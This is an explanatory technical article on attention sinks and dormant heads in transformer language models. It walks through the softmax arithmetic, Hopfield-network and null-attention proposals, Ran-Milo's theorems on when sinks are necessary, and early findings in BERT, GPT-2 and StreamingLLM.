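# Attention Sinks and Dormant Heads as Retrieval with No Matching Key

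## What are attention sinks and dormant heads?

An attention sink is a position in a text, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention inside a transformer language model regardless of what the text is about. A dormant head is an attention head, one of the model's many small lookup units, that contributes almost nothing on a given input. Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink in 2023 while looking for a way to run models on very long streams of text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies on the subject.

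Sinks are odd because attention is the part of the model that brings in relevant information from elsewhere in the text, and the first token rarely holds any. One explanation is that the sink is the default result of a lookup that finds no match.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table, then updates that vector through a stack of layers. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its content at a given depth is the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state to predict the next token.

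In the Llama design, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out in detail, each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP. Each block reads a normalised copy of the hidden state $h$ and adds its result to the original:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\mathrm{norm}(h)), \qquad \mathrm{norm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

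Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. Normalisation gives every hidden state the same length, so a block responds only to the direction of $h$, not its size. Since blocks only add to the stream, a block that outputs zero leaves it unchanged, and a head whose output is close enough to zero is a no-op.

The MLP handles each token separately. It expands the token's vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. Only attention moves information between positions.

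### One attention head

Let $x_i$ be the normalised hidden state at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the attention logit. The head divides it by the square root of $d_{\text{head}}$, the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns the results into weights:

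$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, which sets the logits for all later positions to minus infinity and so their weights to zero. Without it the model could read the token it is supposed to predict. The mask also leaves the first token with nothing to attend to but itself, so $a_{11}$ is always 1. (Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which lets the score depend on distance. The formula is otherwise the same.)

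An attention block runs many heads in parallel. The 7B model that Sun and colleagues trained has 32 heads per block, each using vectors of length 128. The block concatenates the 32 head outputs, multiplies them by a learned matrix called the output projection $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream.

The names query, key and value come from retrieval, and the analogy is fairly accurate. The query is a search request, each key is a label that the request can match, and each value is the content filed under that label. In "Winter is cold", an imaginary head that links verbs to their subjects would match its query at "is" to the key at "Winter" and return mostly the value of "Winter". Unlike an ordinary database, which can report that no entry matches, a head always returns a weighted average of all the values in view. Because the weights sum to one, the head has no separate signal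 for a failed search.

### What a sink looks like

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 3.1 8B on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", preceded by the usual beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. In layer 24, many heads placed much of their attention weight on the BOS token, from positions as different as "warm" and the final full stop. The BOS token's value vectors were also much smaller on average than those of the other tokens, and its hidden state was much larger from layer 1 to layer 30. They call these three features attention sinks, value-state drains and residual-state peaks, and found them together in many pretrained models.

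Attention sinks can form without a BOS token. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has none, and the first ordinary token serves as its sink. On the same two sentences, the full stop became a sink in OLMo as well.

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, but the value-state drain lets the head output almost nothing by attending mostly to a sink. Suppose, as an invented example, that a head puts 0.95 of its weight on a sink whose value vector has length 0.1 and spreads the other 0.05 over tokens whose value vectors have length 1. Its output has length at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145, compared with 1 if it had put all its weight on one ordinary token.

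The large hidden state gets its size from a handful of entries, called massive activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) recorded one of 17,536 on the first token in layer 8 of Pythia-410M, a small research model. Sun and colleagues found that in Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the MLP in block 14 writes these values into the stream, and blocks 70 and 72 remove them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. They persist in between because the other blocks add only much smaller values.

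Normalisation explains how the token with the largest hidden state can have the smallest value vector. When a few entries dominate a vector, normalisation caps them at $\sqrt{d}$ and shrinks all the others towards zero. Every token with massive activations therefore reaches the head as nearly the same sparse vector, whatever word it started from. The value matrix $W_V$ can learn to map that vector to a short one, and the key matrix $W_K$ can learn to map it to a key that matches most queries. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found this combination in LLaMA3-8B Base. The first token's key is also short, but it points in almost the same direction as the queries from later positions, which is enough to give it the highest logit.

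Massive activations are not part of the definition of a sink. Sun and colleagues trained versions of their 7B model from scratch with different normalisation. When they also normalised the output of each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a separate test in which weakening the gradient through the value path suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. So massive activations seem to be one way that sinks can form, and the way they form in standard models.

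### Active and dormant heads

Guo and colleagues call a head active on a given token if it adds something substantial to the residual stream, and dormant if it adds very little. The same head can be active on some inputs and dormant on others. For example, head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia prose.

An attention sink makes a head dormant only if the sink's value vector is close to zero, because a sink is a property of the attention weights and dormancy is a property of the output. Much early work inferred dormancy directly from the weights. If the sink's value is not small, a head that attends to it from every position adds nearly the same vector at each one, and later layers may well use this constant shift. A head can also be dormant without a sink. Its output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it will be small whenever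 those vectors are small, however evenly the weights are spread.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measured how far the two notions diverge. They scored every head of Llama-3.1-8B in twelve ways, some based on attention weights, some on the size of the value vectors and some on the size of the head's output, and set each cutoff to flag about 10% of heads. One score flagged the heads that attend most to the first token. Apart from a rescaled version of that score, no other score shared more than 19% of its flagged heads with it. Searching for idle heads by looking for sinks therefore gives a mostly different list from measuring outputs.

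Raw length is a poor standard for calling a head's output small, since a value vector of length 1.0 can be the largest in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B and the smallest in its last. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore also divide each head's average output length by the average for its layer, so a cutoff of 0.1 picks out heads below a tenth of that average. They measure before the output projection, $W_O$, while Guo and colleagues measure value vectors after it, reasoning that this is what the residual stream receives. The choice could matter for a borderline head, because $W_O$ can stretch a short vector or shrink a long one.

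### Counting sinks, and how far to trust the count

Most papers that report how many sinks a model has use a measure from Gu and colleagues. For each head, take the average attention that all positions in a sequence of $T$ tokens pay to the first one:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1}$$

A head counts as having a sink if $\alpha_1$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, and the sink metric is the percentage of the model's heads that pass. Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 0.3 and $T$ at 64. At that length, a head that spread its attention evenly over every token in view would have an $\alpha_1$ of about 0.07, roughly a quarter of the threshold. LLaMA3-8B Base scores 99.02% on ordinary text, which means that nearly every head gives the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. The first token's share of the attention can be much lower than 99%.

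Gu and colleagues found that the metric tends to fall as sequences get longer, and falls more steeply under a stricter threshold, so they fix the sequence length $T$ when comparing models. They say there is "no principal way" to choose the threshold, and they settled on 0.3 because it was strict but still fairly insensitive to length.

Trends mostly stay the same when the threshold changes. For example, the comparisons in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) hold at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Finer claims are less robust. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) used 24 combinations of settings to locate the depth at which sinks first appear. The median depth was always 4 for Qwen2.5 but ranged from 6 to 11 for GLM-Z1.

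Absolute counts of dormant heads are the least reliable. To flag 15% of heads in OLMo-2 7B Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a different first-token attention cutoff on each of three question-answering benchmarks: 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. The usual cutoff of 0.3 is higher than all three, so it would flag fewer than 15% of this model's heads on each benchmark. Prompt length may explain part of the spread, because the MMLU and WinoGrande prompts include five worked examples and the PIQA prompts include none.

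Another definition, in the survey by Su and colleagues, compares the total attention a token receives with the average over all tokens, and the survey mentions a cutoff of 1,000 times that average. Within a single head, the weights at each position sum to one, so the average total is exactly 1, and no token could pass that cutoff in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Su and colleagues also require that the token receive far more attention than the little information it carries would warrant, which can't be checked from the attention weights alone.

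That mismatch needs explaining. Su and colleagues describe a widely discussed explanation, in which softmax makes a head distribute its attention "even when no strongly relevant key is available", and the surplus collects on a harmless token. We call this null retrieval. If this is right, a head should attend to the sink when nothing in the text matches its query, and to the match when there is one. Its output at the sink should be close to zero, and a head with another way to output nothing should not need a sink. Other researchers think attention to the first token has its own function, such as keeping the hidden states of different tokens from blending together over many layers.

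## What does softmax attention return when no key matches?

When a head's query matches nothing in the text and the head has no sink, softmax attention returns an average of all the values in view, weighted roughly equally, which can be far from zero. A sink changes this only if its key scores much higher than the other keys.

### The default is an average

Suppose a head looks back over $n$ tokens whose keys have nothing to do with its query, so that every key gets the same logit, 0. (Logits in this section are the scores after division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the numbers that softmax exponentiates.) Each token then receives weight $1/n$, and the output is the mean of the values:

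$$o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j = \bar v$$

The result would be the same if every logit were −50 instead of 0, because the factor $e^{-50}$ would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a head can't shrink its output by lowering all its scores by the same amount. A query of all zeros doesn't help either. Gong (2026), in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, points out that it makes every dot product 0, so the head again returns the average of the visible values.

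Averaging is an unreliable way to output zero, because the size of that average depends on the values and how many there are. A thousand vectors of length 1 pointing in unrelated directions have a mean of length about 0.03, which might be close enough to zero. Ten such vectors have a mean of length about 0.32, so the same head would be noisier near the start of a text. If the values share a component, the mean keeps it however many tokens there are. The value matrix could learn to remove whatever all tokens have in common, but what the tokens share within a recipe differs from what they share within a Python file.

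### The margin a sink needs

Now add a sink whose logit is $a$ and whose value is the zero vector. Its weight $w$ and the head's output are

$$w = \frac{e^a}{e^a + n}, \qquad o = (1-w)\,\bar v$$

The sink takes weight away from the other tokens, so the mean shrinks by the factor $1-w$. Solving for the logit gives

$$a = \ln n + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

For 1,000 irrelevant tokens and a sink weight of 0.99, the margin is 6.9 + 4.6 = 11.5, and the output falls to 1% of the mean. With query and key vectors of length 128, a margin of 11.5 after scaling corresponds to a raw dot product of about 130.

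| Irrelevant tokens | Logit for $w$ = 0.9 | Logit for $w$ = 0.99 | Logit for $w$ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| 100,000 | 13.7 | 16.1 | 18.4 |

The required margin grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. A sink with a fixed logit of 11.5 takes 99% of the weight over 1,000 tokens but only 50% over 100,000, so a head that was silent in a short document would output half of the mean in a long one. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that in a network built from MLPs and softmax attention, with a fixed vocabulary, no head can stay sharp as its input keeps growing.

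The sink also affects what happens when there is a match. Suppose one relevant key with logit $b$ appears among the 1,000 irrelevant ones. With no sink, $b$ = 11.5 gives it 99% of the weight. With a sink at 11.5, the relevant key and the sink get about half each, and the relevant key needs a logit of 16.1 to reach 99%. The sink's logit works as a cutoff, because a key gets very little weight if it scores well below the sink and most of the weight if it scores well above.

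### Attention as an associative memory

The retrieval analogy has an exact mathematical form, which makes the missing "not found" result easier to see. A Hopfield network is a memory that stores a set of patterns and, when given a partial or noisy one, returns the closest match. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, defined a version with continuous values. It stores patterns $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and starts from a state $\xi$, which plays the role of the query. Each state has an energy,

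$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot \xi} + \frac{1}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2 + \text{const}$$

and the network lowers it by repeatedly applying

$$\xi_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi)_i\; x_i$$

where $X$ holds the patterns as columns and $\beta$ controls how sharply the network picks between them. If the patterns are keys, the state is a query, $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ and a value matrix multiplies the result, one update is a transformer attention head.

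The memory's output depends on how far apart the stored patterns are. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation $\Delta_i$ of a pattern as its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. When $\Delta_i$ is large and the state starts near the pattern, one update lands close to it, with an error that shrinks exponentially in $\beta\Delta_i$. The error bound also includes a factor of $N-1$, so the separation has to outgrow $\ln N$, just as the sink's logit has to outgrow $\ln n$. When a few patterns resemble each other and differ from the rest, the memory can settle on the average of that group. When no pattern stands out, it settles near the mean of all of them, with every weight close to $1/N$. The energy has no minimum that corresponds to an empty answer unless one of the stored patterns is empty.

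Sharper versions of softmax do not remove this problem. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) replaces softmax with functions that can set some weights to exactly zero. One of them, sparsemax, picks the nonnegative weights summing to one that are closest to the raw logits. It gives a pattern all the weight once its logit leads every other by 1, however many competitors there are. A sink would therefore need a lead of 1, compared with 11.5 for softmax over 1,000 tokens. But as Gong notes, sparsemax weights still sum to one, so a head can't give zero weight to everything. A thousand keys with equal logits still produce the plain mean of their values, so the head still needs a sink to return nothing.

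### Adding a null pattern

The direct fix is to store an empty pattern. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post published in July of that year, proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(z)_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{1 + \sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

Adding 1 to the denominator is the same as adding an invisible token with logit 0 and a zero value vector, since $e^0 = 1$. Miller nearly named the function "ghostmax" for that reason. The ratio between any two weights doesn't change, but their sum can now fall anywhere between 0 and 1. As all $k$ logits go to minus infinity together, each ordinary softmax weight stays at $1/k$, while each of Miller's goes to 0. He described multi-head attention as "a deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed", and he blamed the forced choice for the extreme values that make models hard to compress. He ran no experiments but suggested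 putting a zero vector before every input and retraining. In a model that adds no bias or position vector, the zero vector would pass through every layer unchanged and add 1 to every later denominator. Gong derives the same effect in general, showing that a token with a zero key and a zero value multiplies all the existing weights by $Z/(Z+1)$, where $Z$ is the old denominator.

*Outlier-Efficient Hopfield Layers for Large Transformer-Based Models* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) derives the corresponding Hopfield network. Every vector gets one extra dimension. The query has a 0 there, and a special pattern $\Omega$ has zeros everywhere else, so the dot product of $\Omega$ with any query is 0. All stored patterns judged irrelevant map to $\Omega$. The sum inside the energy gains a term $e^{0} = 1$, and minimising the new energy gives an update that uses Miller's function. One step of this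 update is his attention formula. If each of $K$ irrelevant patterns gets its own null pattern, the 1 becomes $K$.

This derivation assumes that the irrelevant patterns are already known or can be found with a similarity threshold, whereas a trained head has to learn to identify them. Hu and colleagues also prove a smaller upper bound on the retrieval error than for the original network, but this does not imply a smaller error on every query. They guarantee a smaller error only when the original network's output points far enough away from the target pattern.

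How much does the extra 1 do on its own? Almost nothing, if the irrelevant keys stay at logit 0. With 1,000 of them, the null option gets a weight of 1/1,001 and the head returns 99.9% of the mean. To output 1% of the mean, the head has to push all the content logits down to some value $-b$ with

$$\frac{n e^{-b}}{1 + n e^{-b}} = 0.01, \qquad b = \ln n + \ln 99 = 11.5$$

This is the margin the sink needed, with the sign reversed. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so raising one key's score by 11.5 has the same effect on the output as lowering the scores of the other thousand keys by 11.5.

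With ordinary softmax, getting the margin requires some token in the text to acquire a near-zero value and a key that most queries match. Miller's version avoids this because its null option has a value of exactly zero and exists at every position, including the first. But the content keys now need a shared component that points away from the query, so that their logits can all fall together. Pretraining experiments with a null option could test whether a model learns this easily and whether it then drops its sinks.

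### A task that forces a sink

By this arithmetic, a sink is one way to output nothing. Ran-Milo (2026) argues in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that for some tasks it is the only way softmax attention can do so. He modeled his task on heads in real models, such as one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the BOS token.

Each input is a sequence of $L$ vectors. The first coordinate is 1 only for the BOS token, the second is 1 only for a single trigger token at a random position $j$, and the third is 1 for every other ("ordinary") token. The remaining coordinates hold random content, except in the BOS token, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the mean of the tokens from position 2 through the trigger. Everywhere else it must output the zero vector. Ran-Milo defines the loss $\eta$ as the model's largest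 error over all possible inputs and positions.

Theorem 1 concerns a single attention head with no residual connection or MLP. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model with loss at most $\eta$ puts at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention on the BOS token at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs. The proof is by contradiction, where $V$ denotes the value matrix combined with the output projection.

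1. The BOS token's value must be close to zero. The first position can attend only to itself, so its output is $V x_1$. The correct output there is zero, and the model is never wrong by more than $\eta$, so $\lVert V x_1\rVert \le \eta$.
2. An ordinary token's weight times its value must also be small. Take a sequence that begins with BOS and an ordinary token $x$. The output at position 2 is $a_{21}Vx_1 + a_{22}Vx$, and it has to be within $\eta$ of zero. The first term is at most $\eta$ in length, so the second is at most $2\eta$. Extra tokens in a longer sequence can only lower a given softmax weight. With a similar argument for three tokens, this bounds the contribution of any ordinary token, at any other ordinary position, by $4\eta$.
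3. Suppose now that there is no sink. Then, however small the loss, ordinary positions give a weight of more than $\varepsilon$ to tokens other than BOS on some fixed share of inputs. There are finitely many positions, so at least one of them receives some minimum weight $\gamma$ on a fixed share of inputs. Since weight times value is at most $4\eta$, the value of the token there is at most $4\eta/\gamma$ long. $V$ must be nearly erasing a substantial set of ordinary tokens.
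4. A set that substantial can't be too thin in any direction, because the content has a bounded probability density. For each content coordinate it contains two tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that are identical except in that coordinate, where they differ by some fixed amount.
5. Place each of them before the same trigger $t$, giving the sequences (BOS, $z$, $t$) and (BOS, $z'$, $t$). The correct outputs at the trigger are $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$, which differ by a fixed amount. The model's output is $a_{31}Vx_1 + a_{32}Vz + a_{33}Vt$, and the first two terms are nearly zero. Both outputs are therefore close to multiples of the same vector $Vt$. There are at least two content coordinates, so at least one of them points well away from $Vt$, and in that direction the model's two outputs are nearly equal while the correct ones are not. For a small enough $\eta$ this is impossible.

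The proof needs one more step for positions after the trigger, because they can attend to the trigger token. Its value can't be small, since a trigger at position 2 has to output itself, so later positions must give it almost no weight. Ran-Milo shows that moving the trigger to the end of the sequence reduces this case to the one already solved.

The head uses the same value matrix at every position. That matrix must preserve the content of ordinary tokens for the trigger, so an ordinary position that attends to those tokens will output something. Only the attention weights can change from one query to the next, and they must sum to one, so an ordinary position must put its weight on the BOS token to output nothing.

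Ran-Milo notes that the proof requires only that the weights always sum to at least some positive constant and that adding a key never raises an existing key's weight. Sparsemax has both properties. Miller's function lacks the first, and it can solve the task without a sink if ordinary queries give every key a very negative logit and the trigger's query gives every key except BOS the same large positive logit. The error goes to zero as these logits grow in magnitude.

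Ran-Milo proves a much weaker result for several layers. By Theorem 2, if a stack of single-head layers has small enough loss, at least one layer must put a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ on BOS at some non-trigger position after BOS. Without residual connections or MLPs, the whole stack reduces to one weighted average of the inputs, with one combined value matrix. The proof uses only position 2, which can attend only to BOS and itself. The second token's share of the combined average is the product of its weights on itself in every layer. If no layer had a sink there, each of these weights would be at least $\varepsilon$ and their product at least $\varepsilon^D$ for $D$ layers, which leads to the same contradiction.

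Theorem 3 replaces softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides by the number of positions other than BOS. The weights need not sum to one. Ran-Milo gives explicit matrices under which the score from position $i$ to position $k$ is 1 if $i$ is the trigger and $k$ is not BOS, and 0 otherwise. At the trigger, each non-BOS token gets a weight of $1/(j-1)$, which gives the required mean. At every other position, all the weights are zero. The loss is exactly zero, and no position attends to BOS.

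He then trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens. The single-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position, with almost no variation over 1,000 test inputs. The ReLU version put almost none there and was about as accurate. In a softmax model with two layers, two heads per layer and residual connections, all four heads developed sinks. In a softmax model with four layers and four heads, some heads did not develop sinks, and one head in the last layer put almost no weight on BOS at any later position. No head in the matching ReLU models had a sink.

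### How far the theorems reach

Ran-Milo's experiments support the link between softmax and sinks more broadly than his theorems do. For his sequence length and content distribution, the proof guarantees a sink weight of 0.9 only when the worst-case error is below about 0.00002. His models formed sinks even though training stopped once every error in a batch was below 0.01. The proof's constants are therefore probably very loose, but the theorem doesn't account for sinks at that accuracy. With 32 layers, the proof of Theorem 2 needs a loss below about one ten-billionth to guarantee even a weight of one half. Language models learn from average error over a huge range of text, and nothing in their training requires a particular head to output exactly zero.

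The restriction to one head matters more, because two heads in the same layer can solve the task with no sink at any ordinary position. In this construction, the second head's value matrix is the negative of the first's, and both heads spread their attention evenly at ordinary positions, so their outputs cancel. At the trigger, the first head averages the content and the second attends to BOS, whose value is zero, so their outputs sum to the required mean. Theorem 1 therefore does not carry over to the multi-head layers that language models use. Ran-Milo's multi-head models developed sinks, but that was only one of the solutions training could have found.

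Another problem for Theorem 2 is that it leaves out residual connections, which let a head in a real model output zero and leave the token unchanged. Each layer in the theorem's stack replaces the token, so a layer that output zero would erase it, and the stack has no equivalent of a sink that leaves the token as it was.

The task also includes a suitable sink, the BOS token, which has no content, comes first in every sequence and has a target output of zero. Step 1 of the proof depends on all three properties. A single softmax layer could not solve the task if sequences started with an ordinary token, because the first position would have to erase its own content. In a model like OLMo, where an ordinary word serves as the sink, earlier layers have to remove most of that word's content. Ran-Milo's setup leaves out this process.

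A single softmax head needs a sink if it must output nothing on most inputs and an average on a few, but a head with a sink isn't necessarily doing this. The sink could exist for some other reason and happen to have a small value.

### Three situations behind "no matching key"

The phrase "no matching key" is natural for a failed lookup, but it can describe quite different events inside a head.

The text may contain nothing relevant. For example, a head that links a pronoun to an earlier name has nothing to match if no name has appeared. The query is still a real search request, so inserting a name before the pronoun should change the head's behaviour.

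The current token may not need the head at all. At a comma, for example, the same head has nothing to look for, so adding names to the text should make no difference. Ran-Milo's task is of this kind. Whether a position should output something depends only on whether it holds the trigger, not on earlier tokens, so his theorems cover unneeded heads but not failed searches. He expects the analysis to extend to lookups of a specific earlier token but leaves the full class of such tasks to future work. Gong's proposed fix addresses a similar case. It multiplies a token's output by a factor that is zero when the token's hidden state is zero, so an empty token neither reads nor contributes anything. That factor is the same for every head in the layer, so it can't switch off just one head for a token.

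Mathematically, though, the sink's key always matches. The sink gets 99% of the weight because its key has by far the largest dot product with the query. As this would require, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key points in almost the same direction as later queries. A head that attends to the sink has found a matching entry that holds nothing. This outcome is a default only because of training, since softmax itself defaults to the mean of the values.

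The source of the margin distinguishes these situations. If the sink's logit is about the same for every query, it works as a fixed cutoff, and the head turns on when another key's logit exceeds it. If the sink's logit is high for some tokens and low for others, the query is switching the head off. Both would produce the same bright first column in a plot of the attention weights.

### What null retrieval predicts

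If attending to a sink amounts to retrieving nothing, four things should hold in trained models.

1. The sink's value vector should be small compared with those of other tokens. At a weight of 0.99, a sink value as long as the others would make up most of the output. This prediction separates null retrieval from the idea that the sink adds a useful constant vector. It doesn't separate it from the idea that sinks limit mixing between tokens, which also calls for a small value.
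2. Replacing a head's output with zero should cost almost nothing on inputs where the head attends to the sink, and should hurt on inputs where it doesn't. Hiding the sink token from the head is a different intervention. The remaining 1% of the weight would be scaled back up to 100%, and in the example with 1,000 tokens the output would jump from 1% of the mean to all of it. Hiding the sink should therefore do damage even though the token carries no information.
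3. When a relevant key appears, attention should move from the sink to that key, and the switch should come at about the point where the key's logit passes the sink's. A head that stays on the sink at a token which has no use for it would not count against the prediction. A head that needs the information and still stays on the sink would.
4. A model trained with another way to output nothing, such as Miller's extra 1, should do without sinks and predict text just as well. If the sinks persist, the requirement that weights sum to one is not what sustains them. If they vanish and the model gets worse, they were probably doing something besides giving heads a way to output nothing.

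## How were attention sinks discovered, and how common are they?

Researchers first described attention sinks in 2019, in the language models BERT and GPT-2, and thought this attention did nothing. The name comes from a 2023 study in which Llama 2 stopped making sensible predictions once its first few tokens were no longer in memory. Researchers have since found sinks in most of the open-weight language models they have checked. Sinks also appear in translation and vision models, often on a token other than the first.

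### BERT and GPT-2

BERT, which Google released in 2018, has no causal mask, so every position can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Each input starts with a CLS marker, and a SEP separator follows each passage.

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens through BERT and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the two SEP tokens in each segment, which would get about 1/64 of it if attention were spread evenly. Early-layer heads favoured CLS instead, and those in the deepest layers favoured full stops and commas.

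Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to SEP serves as a no-op for a head whose function does not apply. For example, head 10 in layer 8 links the direct object of a sentence to its verb, picking the right verb 86.8% of the time, and from words that are not nouns it attends mostly to SEP. If SEP instead gathered a summary of the passage for other heads to read, the SEP positions should attend broadly to the text, but they put more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other.

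They then measured how strongly BERT's training loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to SEP becomes high, the response for SEP was very small. The chain rule gives this response as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j$$

so a small response means that SEP's value vector is short, or points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. A no-op needs exactly that. The result does not mean that a head could move its attention off SEP at no cost, because in a real head the weight would have to go to other tokens, whose values do matter.

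*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, describes work showing that the apparent attention to special tokens shrinks when researchers measure the length of each attention-weighted vector instead of the weight alone. BERT's sinks also depend on the input. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found very little attention to CLS or SEP when the text was source code. Some heads may have used brackets or semicolons as sinks instead, which a count of only CLS and SEP would miss.

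In GPT-2, which has a causal mask, the sink is the first token. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured attention in the smallest GPT-2 on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences averaging about 28 tokens. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. A head that spread its attention evenly over the tokens visible to it would give the first token of a 28-token sentence about 14%.

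Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and wrote that tokens seemed to attend there "by default when no relevant tokens were found elsewhere in the sequence". This is already the null-retrieval reading, but they did not test it. They removed the first token from their analysis because it was uninformative. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) later found much the same pattern in GPT2-Medium on web text, where the first token received 52% of all attention and was the most attended token for 76% of query-head pairs.

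### What happens when the first tokens leave the cache

For four years, sinks were mainly a nuisance to people trying to read attention maps. Then Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), who were looking for a way to let a chatbot run indefinitely, showed in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that models can depend heavily on sinks.

A language model generates one token at a time. It stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them, and searches the cache with each new query. The cache grows with the text, and the model's accuracy falls once the text is longer than the sequences the model was trained on, about 4,000 tokens for Llama 2.

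An obvious fix, known as window attention, is to keep only the most recent cache entries so that memory use stays constant. But the model's predictions collapsed as soon as the first tokens left the cache, although one would expect it to lose little beyond its knowledge of the distant text.

Xiao and colleagues measured the collapse with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to choosing evenly among five tokens. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead reduced the perplexity to 5.40.

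Recomputing the keys and values of the whole window for every new token also works, but it is slower. It presumably avoids the collapse because the oldest token in the window then passes through the model as the first token of a new sequence, and so becomes a sink. Under window attention, the remaining keys were computed when an earlier token was the sink, and that token is no longer in the window.

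StreamingLLM, the method Xiao and colleagues proposed, permanently keeps the first few tokens along with a moving window of recent ones. It numbers positions by their place in the cache, so the sink tokens always appear directly before the recent text, however much text it has deleted in between. Perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens, and processing each token was up to 22.2 times faster than with recomputation. The model still can't access the deleted text.

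"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" also tested Llama-2-70B-Chat on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fed to the model as one continuous stream. The model answered 0.12% of the questions correctly with window attention and 91.37% with StreamingLLM, compared with 91.29% when it saw each question separately.

To test how many of the first tokens a model needs, Xiao and colleagues varied how many they kept in the cache. The table gives the resulting perplexities on 400,000 tokens of books. The cache held 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models, including any first tokens kept.

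| Model | None kept | First 1 | First 2 | First 4 | First 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping four, but only Llama-2-7B gains anything from more than one. They suggest that this is because Llama 2's training text was cut into chunks after the start markers had been added, so that a more or less random token usually came first. (A model that they pretrained with a dedicated sink token needed only that token.)

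The damage from losing the first tokens also varies widely between models. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose about 350-fold, while Falcon-7B's rose by about half. Falcon may rely less on its first token, or it may have other sinks inside the window, and we can't determine which from perplexity alone.

### Position, content and the denominator

The first tokens might matter because of their content or their position. Xiao and colleagues tested this by replacing the first four tokens with newlines. Llama-2-13B's perplexity was 5.60 with the newlines, 5.40 with the original tokens, and 5,158 with neither. The newlines contain no information about the test book, so nearly all of the benefit must come from having some token at the start.

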